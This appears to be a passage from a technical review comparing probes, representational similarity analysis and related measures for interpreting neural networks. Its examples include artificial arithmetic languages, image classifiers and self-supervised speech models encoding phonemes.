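The choice of property matters in the same way. Two systems that contain the same information about a detailed property must also contain the same information about any coarser version of it. If they match on individual phonemes, they also match on vowels versus consonants, but the reverse need not hold. In networks trained on 100 image classes, Almudévar and Ortega found that pairs of layers were almost always at least as similar for 20 broader classes as for the original 100. Full similarity, in which each system can reconstruct the other, guarantees similarity on every property of the input. But many pairs of layers supported nearly the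 same classification accuracy even though they reconstructed each other poorly.

Almudévar and Ortega's proofs are general, but their experiments cover only image classifiers and compare only layers from the same type of network. They did not test Transformers or language data.

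## Experiments in which the right answer is known

When a probe and a similarity score disagree about a speech model, researchers usually can't say that either is wrong, because nobody knows what the model encodes. In some experiments, researchers avoid this problem by designing the language, the training task or the organisation of the network themselves. They then check whether a method finds what they built in.

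### Arithmetic expressions and their trees

*Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language* (Chrupała and Alishahi, 2019) uses an artificial language of bracketed sums and differences, such as ((6+2)-(3+7)). All arithmetic is modulo 10, so the left bracket gives 8, the right gives 0 and the whole expression gives 8. Every expression has exactly one syntax tree and one value.

Three recurrent networks were trained to read an arithmetic expression symbol by symbol, each ending with one activation of 128 numbers. The first learned to output the expression's value, the second to output the depth of its syntax tree, and the third to rewrite it with the operators in front, as in (-(+62)(+37)). All three made almost no errors, so each final activation must contain the information its task required. A fourth network was left untrained, with random weights.

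Value and depth are single numbers, which a regression probe can predict. A whole tree is harder to predict, but RSA needs only a measure of how similar two trees are. Chrupała and Alishahi used a tree kernel, which counts the fragments that two trees share. The tree for "the apple" is a noun phrase that branches into a determiner and a noun, and it has six fragments:

- the determiner with its word, "the"
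- the noun with its word, "apple"
- the noun phrase with both words filled in
- the noun phrase with only "the" filled in
- the noun phrase with only "apple" filled in
- the noun phrase with neither word filled in

"The pear" shares three of these: the determiner with "the", the noun phrase with only "the", and the bare noun phrase. "A pear" shares only the bare noun phrase. To allow for the size of the trees, Chrupała and Alishahi then compute

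$$s_{12}=\frac{K_{12}}{\sqrt{K_{11}K_{22}}}$$

where $K_{12}$ is the number of fragments that trees 1 and 2 share, and $K_{11}$ and $K_{22}$ come from matching each tree with itself. All three trees here have six fragments, so "the apple" has a similarity of 3/6, or 0.5, to "the pear" and 1/6, or 0.17, to "a pear". A discount $\lambda$ can reduce the influence of large fragments by weighting each one by $\lambda$ raised to the number of grammar rules it contains. With $\lambda=0.5$, the two similarities become 0.59 and 0.24.

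Chrupała and Alishahi also introduced RSA-regress, a cross between RSA and a probe. They set aside 200 expressions as anchors and described each of 2,000 test expressions by its similarity to every anchor, once using the activations and once using the trees. A penalised linear regression then predicted the tree similarities from the activation similarities, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true values on held-out expressions. The method works for anything with a similarity measure, as RSA does, but it can also give weight to whatever is informative and ignore the rest, as a probe can.

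The scores below are all correlations, and those for trees use $\lambda=0.5$.

| Network | Probe, depth | RSA, depth | RSA-regress, depth | RSA, trees | RSA-regress, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.57 | −0.33 | 0.63 |
| Trained on value | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Trained on depth | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.97 | −0.06 | 0.87 |
| Trained to rewrite | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.96 |

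All three methods agree about the main task, giving their highest depth score to the network trained on depth and their highest value score to the network trained on value (0.97 for the probe and RSA-regress, 0.62 for RSA). They disagree about properties that a network didn't have to output. In the network trained on value, the probe recovers depth fairly well, but RSA barely detects it. Chrupała and Alishahi explain that RSA compares the activations as a whole with the property, whereas the probe and RSA-regress focus on the part of the activations that encodes it most strongly.

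The trained methods can also make a network appear to encode more than it does. The probe recovers depth better from a network with random weights than from the network trained on value, probably because deep expressions tend to be long and even an untrained network retains some information about length. The score of 0.87 for trees in the depth network looks like equally doubtful evidence of detailed syntax, since depth alone probably predicts much of an expression's similarity to the anchors.

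The rewriting network can write out the whole expression from its final activation, so the activation determines the expression's value. Yet the probe, RSA and RSA-regress all score within 0.02 of zero for value. These scores correctly indicate that the value isn't available in a form the methods can use, but a researcher who concluded that the information was absent would be wrong.

The negative RSA score for random weights adds to the measured gain from training. On trees, RSA rises by 0.86 from the random network to the rewriting network, while RSA-regress rises by only 0.33. Chrupała and Alishahi recommend subtracting the random network's score from the trained network's for RSA but not for RSA-regress. Random and trained activations may predict the trees in entirely different ways, so the difference between their regression scores can hide what training changed.

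They then applied both methods to 2,002 English sentences and BERT, a text Transformer trained mainly to fill in missing words. They replaced every word in the syntax trees with the same placeholder, so "the apple" and "a pear" have identical trees. With $\lambda=1$, the best layer of trained BERT scored 0.18 on RSA, against −0.07 for an untrained copy and −0.01 for simple word counts. The corresponding RSA-regress scores were 0.60, 0.52 and 0.40. Both methods detected an effect of training, and both peaked between layers 15 and 22 of 24. But nobody knows how much syntax BERT encodes, so only the arithmetic experiment can show that a method is wrong. That experiment is limited in turn, because its networks are tiny and its input of 14 written symbols has no equivalent of a speaker's voice.

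### Equal accuracy, unequal variance

A network can also compute two properties equally well but represent one of them far more strongly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent properties of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks reached 100% accuracy on both, including on combinations of inputs they had never seen.

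The network's output layer is a linear decoder that recovers both properties perfectly from the last hidden layer. Lampinen and colleagues then fitted an encoding model, a regression from each property to the activations, and measured how much of the activations' variance it explained. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), gives the shares as over 50% for the easy property and around 5% for the hard one. For a single label, linear CKA is proportional to this share, so the easy property's CKA with the layer would be about ten times the hard one's.

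The weakly represented property still affected the network's output. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction associated with the hard property, the network's answer for that property flipped on every test input, while its answers for the easy one stayed the same. Flipping the hard property's answer took a smaller shift than flipping the easy one's. Reducing the activations to their top two principal components would leave accuracy perfect on the easy property but at chance on the hard one.

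Learning order explains part of the imbalance. Networks learn simple properties first, and training on the hard property before the easy one narrowed the gap. The rest arises because a complicated property can be computed in several ways. For example, "exactly one of X and Y" can be computed as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and each method leaves different intermediate results in the activations. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard property first and counted every pattern of its four inputs towards its share of the variance, the gap disappeared. A property present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them.

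Comparisons between networks have the same problem. Under RSA, two networks that both computed odd-or-even properties could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple properties. Switching from Euclidean to cosine distance gave much the same result. In the follow-up, a network trained on both an easy and a hard property looked very similar to one trained only on the easy property and very different from one trained only on the hard property. These results are wrong if RSA is meant to measure whether two networks compute the same thing.

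The experiments closest to language used Transformers trained to answer questions about sentences from a small English grammar. Sentence structure explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, the part that reads the sentence. Just before the output, the identity of the nouns explained far more variance than their number (singular or plural). Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible answers, since a property with many values needs many separate outputs. A similarity score might therefore reflect word identity more than grammatical number in a real language model, even if the model used both reliably.

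The direction of the bias varies, though. Image networks with shortcut connections between layers represented shape more strongly than colour, although shape was harder to learn. Small networks also represented the harder property slightly more strongly when they were trained with Adam, a common optimisation method, and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. These networks were supervised and had a separate output for every property, so researchers could check that they computed two properties equally well before comparing how strongly they represented them. HuBERT has no phoneme output, so researchers can't check this in the same way for two phonetic properties.

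Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a better similarity measure would solve the problem. A measure that ignored variance would amplify noise, and in a layer that feeds only two outputs, all but two dimensions are irrelevant to what the network does. Interventions such as the shift described above help, but researchers usually use the same biased methods to choose which directions to shift.

Their extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Such a system uses its information correctly at every step, but a linear decoder may not be able to recover that information at any step. Homomorphic encryption is generally too slow for practical use, which may be one reason trained networks use simpler formats.

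### Semantic structure during training

*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tracked RSA scores during training on languages whose semantic structure was designed in advance. It started from neural collapse, a theory which predicts that a classifier trained until its error is close to zero will give inputs with the same label the same activation and place different labels equally far apart, provided that each input has exactly one correct label and the labels are equally common. Long stretches of text almost never repeat, so each one in a training set usually has a single next word as its label. On this theory, a language model trained for long enough should lose all trace of which contexts are similar in meaning.

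The simplest language used by Zhao and colleagues has two colours and four shapes. An input consists of a unique number, a shade such as dark red, and a variety of shape such as small circle. The correct output for this example is "red circle". The eight output labels do not indicate that a red circle is more like a red square than like a blue star. Zhao and colleagues trained Transformers of several sizes on 800 such inputs and compared the final layer with two measures of similarity between inputs. One counted how many attributes two inputs shared, and the other recorded only whether they had the same label.

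Early in training, the RSA score for shared attributes rose sharply, to nearly 1 in some models. It then fell, while the score for labels kept rising. The same pattern appeared in two languages with more complex rules. In one, the categories of the subject and verb together determined the object. In the other, a bracketed syntax tree determined which earlier word set the category of the next word. The narrowest models trained on this second language kept much of their semantic structure to the end of training.

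These scores need a control, because two inputs with the same label also share both attributes. In the colour and shape language, a completely collapsed network would still correlate at 0.71 with the description based on shared attributes. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs with different labels, which a collapsed network places at equal distances, and found the same rise and fall. A study of spoken words has the same problem if it includes several recordings of each word, because a model that only recognises repetitions can get a positive RSA score for meaning.

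Zhao and colleagues didn't train probes for colour, but the geometry determines what a linear probe could find. A probe for colour would score 100% both at the semantic peak and after collapse, when the eight points are equally distant from one another and a flat boundary can divide them into any two groups. The probe's accuracy therefore wouldn't reveal the change that RSA would detect. A control task with arbitrary groups would expose the difference. For example, a linear probe could separate red circles and blue squares from red squares and blue circles after collapse, but not if the activations encoded only colour and shape along independent directions.

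The models in these experiments saw the same small dataset 10,000 times. Large language models see most of their training text only once or a few times, so they may never come near collapse. Collapse is strongest in the final layer. In the colour and shape language, earlier layers could keep semantic structure after the final layer had lost much of it. An RSA layer profile may therefore partly reflect how long a model trained.

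### Reorganising the units of an image classifier

Bertram and colleagues instead controlled how individual units were organised in the specialised digit classifiers discussed in the previous section. They recorded how each of 800 units responded to a batch of images and noted which digit it preferred. An added training objective made units with the same preference respond more alike and units with different preferences respond less alike. On RSA and CKA, the specialised classifiers were almost indistinguishable from ordinary ones.

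The measure that did detect the change uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. It treats each unit as a point, positioned by what the unit responds to, and searches for the matching between two networks' units that best preserves the distances among those points.

RSA and CKA did respond to the reorganisation when the added objective was stronger. In a separate series of runs, Bertram and colleagues made that objective five times as strong, and similarity to the unmodified network fell to 0.90 on RSA and 0.94 on CKA, compared with 0.28 on the unit-based measure.

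The evidence that the reorganisation changed behaviour is fairly weak. The specialised networks were less accurate on heavily blurred images, but the difference was statistically significant only when Bertram and colleagues averaged over blur levels. The added objective also made the units more selective, so it's unclear how much of any effect came from the way they were grouped.

RSA and CKA worked as intended here, but they aren't meant to show which units do what, so a high score doesn't establish that two networks work in the same way internally. Two speech models could likewise match on RSA even if one concentrated its phoneme information in a few units and the other spread it over hundreds. The experiment doesn't show how often that happens, because it used a small image network and an objective designed to produce the difference.

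### Recovering known families of models

A looser kind of right answer is a model's origin. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared 35 image models trained on the same dataset. They grouped the models into families by architecture and by whether training used labels, and tested whether each similarity measure rated models from the same family as more alike. Their main score was

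$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}})}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the similarities within a family or between families.

| Measure | How it compares two models | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Similarities between stimuli | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | Similarities between stimuli | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | Pairing of individual units | 3.59 |
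| Procrustes | Best rotation or reflection | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | Any linear map | 2.09 |
| PWCCA (weighted CCA) | Best-correlated linear combinations | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | The same, after dropping weak components | 1.02 |

Of the three measures that fit a direct map from one model to the other, those that allowed more flexible maps separated the families less well. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in brain scans of four people looking at photographs, where the task was to match the same visual region across people.

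The right answer here is how a model was built and trained, so sensitivity to training history raises a measure's ranking. RSA's high ranking therefore doesn't make it the best measure of what a model encodes. In the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues, the same sensitivity made networks that computed the same properties look different. If two model families encode the same objects in differently shaped spaces, linear regression correctly shows that their content is similar, while RSA correctly shows that their geometry differs.

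Wu and colleagues also combined the measures. They turned each one into a network linking similar models, then repeatedly strengthened the links that the other measures supported. The combined score reached a $d'$ of 12.42, whereas simple averaging gave no such improvement. Part of the gain may come from the strengthening itself, which is designed to sharpen clusters.

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, built a broader benchmark that does include language models. It covers 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. The text models are BERT, its smaller variant ALBERT, and SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. The benchmark has six tests:

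- Two tests check whether models with less similar activations also differ more in their accuracy or in their individual predictions.
- Three compare groups of models that Klabunde and colleagues trained differently: on partly random labels, on data with artificial clues to the label, or on altered copies of the training data. A measure should rate models as more alike within a group than across groups.
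- The last checks whether layers that are further apart in a network receive lower similarity scores.

The artificial clues are the most useful for questions about encoding. Klabunde and colleagues train some models on inputs in which the clue always reveals the label, some on inputs in which it is random, and others on inputs between these extremes. They then compare all the models on test inputs with random clues. They therefore know which models were trained with clues that helped predict the label, even if two models reach similar accuracy by other means.

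The tests based on predictions are harder to interpret. Klabunde and colleagues point out that two models with similar activations may give different answers because their final classifiers differ.

The text models in ReSi are classifiers fine-tuned for tasks such as judging sentences from film reviews, and every measure compares one set of activations with another. The benchmark can therefore help a researcher choose between RSA, CKA and other similarity measures for comparing text models, but it doesn't test whether the results of any of these measures match those of a probe for phonemes or syntax.

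## Phonemes in speech models

Most comparisons of probes and similarity scores on speech models concern phonemes. Researchers have no known right answer to check against, so they apply several methods to the same activations and see where the conclusions differ. In the most direct comparison of probes and RSA, Chrupała and colleagues found that the outcome depended on the method and on whether it was applied to single moments of speech or whole recordings.

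### Single frames and whole utterances

Chrupała and colleagues analysed three networks:

- A Transformer speech recogniser that learned from English audiobooks. Its word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words, divided by the number of words spoken) is 2.6% on clean recordings.
- A picture-matching network that learned which spoken caption belongs to which photograph, without any text. It has four recurrent layers, which carry information along from frame to frame.
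- A recurrent recogniser with nearly the same layers, which learned to transcribe those captions. Its word error rate is 24.4%, because Chrupała and colleagues designed it to resemble the picture-matching network rather than to transcribe as well as possible.

They ran every analysis on the trained network and on a copy with random weights. Local analyses treat each frame as a separate item. Global analyses pool a whole utterance into one vector, by plain averaging or with learned weights. The table gives the question behind each analysis and how large the gap was between the trained and untrained networks.

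| Analysis | Question | Gap in the Transformer | Gap in the recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local probe | Which phoneme is this frame part of? | Large | Small |
| Local RSA | Do frames of the same phoneme have similar activations? | Small | Small |
| Global probe | Which phonemes occur anywhere in the utterance? | Large | Large |
| Global RSA | Do utterances with similar phoneme sequences have similar activations? | Large | Large |

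The probes' scores are relative error reductions and the RSA scores are Pearson correlations, so only the gaps and the layer profiles are comparable.

On whole utterances, the probe and RSA agreed, with both clearly separating trained from untrained networks. In the recurrent networks, the gap was already visible at the first recurrent layer. In most analyses, phoneme information was strongest in recurrent layers 3 and 4 of the picture-matching network, and shortly before the last layer of the Transformer. Learned pooling gave more erratic results than averaging, which Chrupała and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of tuning the pooling weights.

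On single frames from the Transformer, the local probe showed a strong effect of training, but local RSA gave low correlations that differed little between the trained and untrained copies. In the recurrent picture-matching network, neither local method showed much effect. A researcher who used only the local probe, a very common choice, would have concluded that training barely changes how recurrent networks encode phonemes. Chrupała and colleagues report that none of the earlier phoneme-probing studies they reviewed gave scores for an untrained network.

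They suggest that local RSA scores are low partly because of a limit on correlations with an unbalanced yes-or-no variable. Two frames either belong to the same phoneme or they don't, and most pairs don't. Suppose that the activation similarities follow a normal distribution and that every matching pair is more similar than every non-matching pair. Even this perfect ordering gives a correlation of only

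$$r_{\max}=\frac{\varphi(z_p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs that match, $z_p$ is the cut-off that leaves a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution above it, and $\varphi(z_p)$ is the height of the curve at that point. If half of the pairs match, the limit is 0.80. With 40 equally common phonemes, only one pair in 40 matches, and the limit falls to 0.37.

This explains the low scores better than it explains the small gap between trained and untrained networks, since the same limit applies to both and 0.37 still leaves room for a difference. Nuisance variation, such as differences in the speaker's voice, probably also contributes.

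### Why random recurrent networks help a probe

For the local probe, the gap between trained and untrained recurrent networks is small because the untrained copies score so well. Their phoneme scores even increase towards the higher layers.

At each time step, a recurrent layer mixes the current activations of the layer below with its own activations from the step before. Chrupała and colleagues point out that this can help a linear probe in two ways, even when the weights are random. The layer recombines the input features, and some of the combinations may be easier to separate with a linear boundary. It also adds information from neighbouring frames. A /t/, for example, consists of a short silence followed by a burst of noise. A frame from the silence could belong to /p/, /t/ or /k/, but an activation that also contains traces of the surrounding sound narrows the choice.

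This is compatible with the rule that no layer can contain information about the input that the layer below lacked. The rule applies to a layer's activations for the whole recording, whereas a local probe uses one frame at a time, and a single frame's activation can gain information from neighbouring frames.

Engineers have used the same effect to build speech recognisers. In reservoir computing, they leave a recurrent network's random weights fixed and train only the linear output units. Triefenbach, Jalalvand and colleagues built a system of this kind that recognises phonemes in continuous speech (*Phoneme Recognition with Large Hierarchical Reservoirs*, 2010). A local probe on an untrained recurrent network is nearly the same device, so its success is weak evidence about what training achieved.

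Untrained Transformers don't give a probe this advantage. From the first layer, each frame's activation combines all the other frames, so random weights produce something close to noise. The local probe scores about the same at every layer of the untrained Transformer.

Pooling removes the untrained recurrent networks' advantage. Chrupała and colleagues explain that the activations of untrained networks, unlike those of trained ones, average out to nearly zero over an utterance, leaving little information for the global probe. As evidence, they show how much the averaged activations vary in each recurrent layer of the picture-matching network.

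The explanation seems incomplete, though. Vectors close to zero can still differ, a linear probe can compensate for their small size with large weights, and cosine similarity ignores size. So either averaging also removed most of the differences that depend on phonemes, or the probe's training stopped before its weights had grown large enough.

### Phoneme order, length and pictures

The two global methods agreed, but they did not test quite the same thing. The global probe predicts which phonemes occur in an utterance and ignores their order, so "cat" (/kæt/) and "tack" (/tæk/) have identical labels. The edit distance used in global RSA depends on order and gives these two words a similarity of 0.33. A network that kept an unordered inventory of sounds could score perfectly on the probe but lower on RSA. Chrupała and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and leave it to future work to separate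 the effect of the method from the effect of what is being tested.

Utterance length could also produce some of the agreement. An utterance of 10 phonemes and one of 30 differ by at least 20 insertions, so their edit-distance similarity can't exceed 0.33. Longer utterances also tend to contain more distinct phonemes, so length can help the global probe. Comparing trained and untrained networks rules out this explanation only if training doesn't change how well a network encodes length.

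Chrupała and colleagues did test one alternative explanation for the picture-matching network. Captions of similar photographs often share words, and therefore phonemes. A layer that encoded only the content of the picture could get a positive RSA score for phoneme sequences. To control for this, they calculated the coefficient of partial determination, or partial $R^2$:

$$R^2_{\text{partial}}=1-\frac{E_{\text{both}}}{E_{\text{pictures}}}$$

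One linear regression uses only the similarity of two captions' photographs to predict the similarity of their phoneme sequences, with squared error $E_{\text{pictures}}$. A second regression also uses the similarity of the captions' activations, with squared error $E_{\text{both}}$. The result is $(E_{\text{pictures}} - E_{\text{both}})/E_{\text{pictures}}$, the fraction of the first regression's error that adding the activations removes.

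For example, suppose activation similarity correlates at 0.4 with phoneme similarity and at 0.5 with picture similarity. If picture and phoneme similarity correlate at 0.8, partial $R^2$ is zero, because picture similarity fully accounts for the RSA score of 0.4. If picture and phoneme similarity correlate at only 0.3, partial $R^2$ is 0.09. Its square root, 0.30, is on the same scale as the original correlation.

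In the top recurrent layers, activation similarities still contributed substantially after this control, so shared picture content doesn't explain the whole RSA score. But these layers may encode whole words rather than phonemes. Captions with the same words also have the same phonemes, so a layer that stored words without dividing them into sounds would produce the same result.

### Dutch sounds and Dutch words

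Probes and distances can also disagree about which of several trained models encodes phonemes best. In *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?*, de Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model encodes Dutch better if it has learned only from Dutch. They trained a wav2vec 2.0 model on 831 hours of Dutch and compared it with three existing models of the same design: one trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks, one on 100,000 hours of European Parliament recordings in 23 languages, and one on 600 hours of everyday sounds other than speech.

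They drew test recordings from Dutch audiobooks and from face-to-face conversations, and averaged the activations within each speech sound. This pooling covers far less time than Chrupała and colleagues' utterance averages, so it doesn't mix one sound's frames with those of the rest of the sentence. They sorted the sounds into 37 categories and applied four measures:

- A linear probe chose among the 37 categories. It learned from some speakers and faced others in the test, with a chance level of 2.7%.
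- An ABX test covered 59 contrasts between similar sounds, with over 222,000 triplets from the audiobooks and over 66,000 from the conversations. A, B and X came from different speakers and different surrounding sounds.
- A silhouette score measured clustering after principal component analysis (PCA) had reduced the activations to the 36 directions with the most variance.
- Another silhouette score relied on linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses the category labels, to select 36 directions.

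The Dutch model had a clear advantage on the probe and the LDA clustering score, which learn from labels, and a less clear one on ABX and PCA clustering, which don't. De Heer Kloots and colleagues divide their methods the same way in their later training study, where only RSA and ABX involve no training.

The two clustering scores differ only in how they select directions. They use the same recordings, number of dimensions, test speakers and formula, so differences in the test material can't explain why one shows the Dutch advantage more clearly.

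De Heer Kloots and colleagues suggest that knowledge specific to Dutch occupies a small subspace, a few directions out of hundreds. A probe or LDA can find those directions, but the directions have little effect on distances across the whole space. This explanation fits the results well, although nobody has confirmed it by removing the proposed subspace and repeating the tests.

Most of the 37 categories also occur in English or the other European languages, which limits the advantage any measure could show. For sounds more typical of Dutch, such as the vowels [yː] and [øː] and the diphthong [œy], the models differed even along the first principal components. Some Dutch-specific knowledge is therefore prominent in the Dutch model's activations, but averaging over all categories can hide it.

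De Heer Kloots and colleagues also compared words, using the 50 most frequent from a vocabulary list for preschool children, with up to nine recordings of each, all by different speakers. Unlike for speech sounds, the untrained measure (PCA) and the trained one (LDA) gave similar clustering scores, and both favoured the Dutch model. Differences between words must therefore be prominent along the directions with the most variance. Averaging over a word's frames might have contributed to this, but de Heer Kloots and colleagues cite earlier work on English models in which probes could also identify words from single frames.

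They also compared the speech models with fastText, a model that assigns each written word a fixed vector based on the words around it. RSA on the audiobooks covered 889 recordings of 297 words. They left out pairs of recordings of the same word, so a model couldn't score well just by recognising repetitions. The Dutch model again scored highest, by a wider margin on conversations than on audiobooks.

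That margin probably reflects speaking style as well as language. The Dutch model's training data included spontaneous conversation, while the English model was trained on books read aloud and the multilingual model on parliamentary debates. The multilingual model's training data included about 4,500 hours of Dutch, more than five times as much as the Dutch model's.

De Heer Kloots and colleagues then trained all four models further to transcribe Dutch, using 78 hours of read speech. The table gives the models' word error rates in per cent.

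| Model | Read speech (same corpus) | Audiobooks | Common Voice | News and telephone speech | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 10.4 | 15.4 | 21.0 | 25.2 | 65.6 |
| Multilingual | 12.7 | 23.1 | 34.2 | 37.2 | 78.8 |
| English | 21.5 | 32.3 | 47.9 | 53.1 | 84.4 |
| Non-speech | 43.5 | 58.6 | 78.4 | 75.7 | 94.9 |

The Dutch model made the fewest errors on every test set, in line with the probe and LDA results. The comparison in the first three columns slightly favours the Dutch model, because its original training data came partly from the same three collections. The last two columns avoid that problem, and the order of the models is the same.

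These error rates suggest that the Dutch advantage is real and that ABX was the less sensitive measure here. They don't show that the transcription system relies on the directions the probe found, because further training changes the model's weights. De Heer Kloots and colleagues propose testing this by removing specific features from the activations.

### Four metrics on discrete codes

Some speech models use vector quantisation, which replaces each activation with the closest vector from a fixed list called a codebook. An utterance then becomes a sequence of code numbers, such as 17, 17, 803, 44. If the codes correspond to phonemes, the model has learned something like a phonemic alphabet without being taught one.

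Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language*, compared four metrics for testing that correspondence in two kinds of network. One learned to match spoken captions with pictures, much like the network in the 2020 comparison, and had its codebook after the first, second or third recurrent layer. The other was self-supervised and learned to reconstruct audio. The researchers varied the codebook size from 32 to 1,024 entries, trained every version three times, and again tested untrained copies.

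The four metrics were a local probe, RSA on whole utterances, ABX on segments of three phonemes, and normalised mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NMI}(X;Y)=\frac{2\,I(X;Y)}{H(X)+H(Y)}$$

$X$ is the code for a frame and $Y$ is the frame's phoneme. The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable each is, and $I(X;Y)$ measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

For discrete codes, the probe and mutual information have to agree closely, and Higy and colleagues show why. A linear probe whose input is a code number has one weight for each combination of code $x$ and phoneme $y$. If each weight is $\ln \hat P(y\mid x)$, the logarithm of how often that phoneme accompanies that code, the probe outputs exactly the observed frequencies. Its average loss then equals $H(Y\mid X)$, the uncertainty about the phoneme that remains once the code is known, and

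$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

The probe amounts to a lookup table, so it has no directions to select or variance to ignore. The two metrics can still differ slightly if the probe is imperfectly trained or if its accuracy is reported instead of its loss, but they gave very similar results in the experiments. In the picture-matching networks, both gave higher scores to codebooks after the first or second recurrent layer than to those after the third, and to larger codebooks than to smaller ones.

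RSA, by contrast, scored the third layer about as high as the second, favoured medium-sized codebooks at the first layer, and gave untrained networks very low scores. Higy and colleagues attribute this difference to what they call purity. Unlike a probe, RSA penalises a representation for including anything besides phonemes.

Higy and colleagues tested whether the speaker's identity might be the impurity by training a probe to recognise speakers from how often each code occurred. In the picture-matching networks, first-layer codes contained more speaker information after training than before, especially with large codebooks. By the third layer, training had effectively removed this information. This pattern matches the RSA scores, but the match is a correlation across networks, and they recommend testing the explanation on artificial representations of known purity.

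Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) support the general idea in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*. They report that these models encode information about speakers and about speech sounds in directions at right angles to each other, as in the invented "cat" and "cut" example.

Speaker differences can affect ABX results considerably when a system groups activations into discrete units. In *Analyzing Speaker Information in Self-Supervised Models to Improve Zero-Resource Speech Processing* (2021), normalising the activations for each speaker improved ABX results only slightly when they were measured before clustering, but by more than 13% (relative) when they were measured afterwards. The improvement also appeared when A, B and X were all from the same speaker. Speaker differences probably affect the clusters, so using one speaker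 within a triplet doesn't fully control for them.

But geometric measures and probes don't always conflict. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) measured how evenly the average activations of different speech sounds spread across directions. Trained and untrained models differed much more on this measure than on the corresponding one for speakers, and probe accuracies for speech sounds and speakers showed the same contrast. The measure uses the average for each sound, which removes much of the variation between individual recordings that affects RSA and ABX.

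### Short segments and large codebooks

ABX differed most from the other three metrics in the picture-matching networks. Its scores differed less between trained and untrained networks, and the codebook size that scored best varied from layer to layer. But Higy and colleagues applied ABX to three-phoneme segments such as "beg" and "bag", and the other metrics to whole utterances.

They therefore recalculated RSA on the short segments and correlated both versions with ABX across the networks.

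| Networks | ABX and RSA on short segments | ABX and RSA on whole utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Picture-matching | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Self-supervised | 0.92 | 0.93 |

In the picture-matching networks, the apparent conflict between ABX and RSA came mostly from a difference in stimulus length. To test whether these networks processed isolated fragments badly because they were trained on full sentences, Higy and colleagues ran them on full utterances and then cut out the codes for each segment. The resulting ABX scores still correlated at only 0.14 with RSA on whole utterances, so unfamiliar input didn't cause the disagreement.

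A more likely cause is the edit distance used in both ABX and RSA. Suppose a large codebook turns one recording of "beg" into the codes 17, 803, 44 and another recording of "beg" into 512, 90, 631. The two sequences share no codes, so their distance is 1, the maximum. The distance from either one to "bag" will probably also be 1, which makes the ABX comparison a tie. With 32 codes, chance matches are more common and distances vary more.

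The distributions of distances fit this explanation. For picture-matching networks with 1,024 codes at the first layer, most distances between short segments were at or near the maximum, giving a skewness of −7.92 (a symmetric distribution has a skewness of zero). The skewness was −1.40 for whole utterances and −1.66 for short segments with 32 codes. Higy and colleagues conclude that probes or mutual information are better for short segments, particularly when comparing codebooks of different sizes.

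The self-supervised networks didn't have this conflict between short and long stimuli. Their smaller codebooks did better on both ABX and RSA, while codebook size had little effect on the probe and mutual information results. Higy and colleagues suggest that the networks differ because the self-supervised codes depend on a short stretch of audio, while recurrent layers in the picture-matching network build up information about the whole utterance.

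The methods disagreed about which codes matched phonemes most closely, but they agreed that none matched very closely. The highest RSA correlations were around 0.3, and the highest mutual information scores were slightly above 0.25.

### ABX and 80-millisecond tokens

The length of audio each code covers matters, as well as the number of codes. Spoken-dialogue systems often use a neural audio codec, a network that compresses speech into tokens from which it can reconstruct the sound. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dialogue system of that name and its codec, Mimi. For every 80 milliseconds of audio, Mimi produces eight tokens, each from its own codebook of 2,048 entries. The first codebook is trained partly to match WavLM, a self-supervised speech model, and the others add acoustic detail.

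Défossez and colleagues call Mimi's first tokens "semantic" but tested them with ABX on three-phoneme segments by a single speaker. The error rate was 8.1%, against 23.3% for a version of Mimi without the WavLM training. SpeechTokenizer, an earlier codec with 20-millisecond frames, had an error rate of 3.3%. According to *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* (2026), "phonetic" would be a more accurate name for what the tokens gain from WavLM. The paper found more phonetic than semantic information in all four kinds of codec it examined.

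*Probing the phon\*, representations of the Mimi codebooks* (Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet, 2026) argues that ABX is the wrong test for tokens as long as Mimi's. Phonemes in the paper's recordings lasted 74 to 82 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 50 milliseconds. A token therefore often covers parts of two or more phonemes, so comparisons between tokens reflect the neighbouring sounds as well as the target phoneme.

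They instead counted how often each token occurred with each phoneme, labelling every token with the phoneme that took up most of its 80 milliseconds. Their score is phone-normalised mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PNMI}=\frac{I(\text{token};\text{phoneme})}{H(\text{phoneme})}$$

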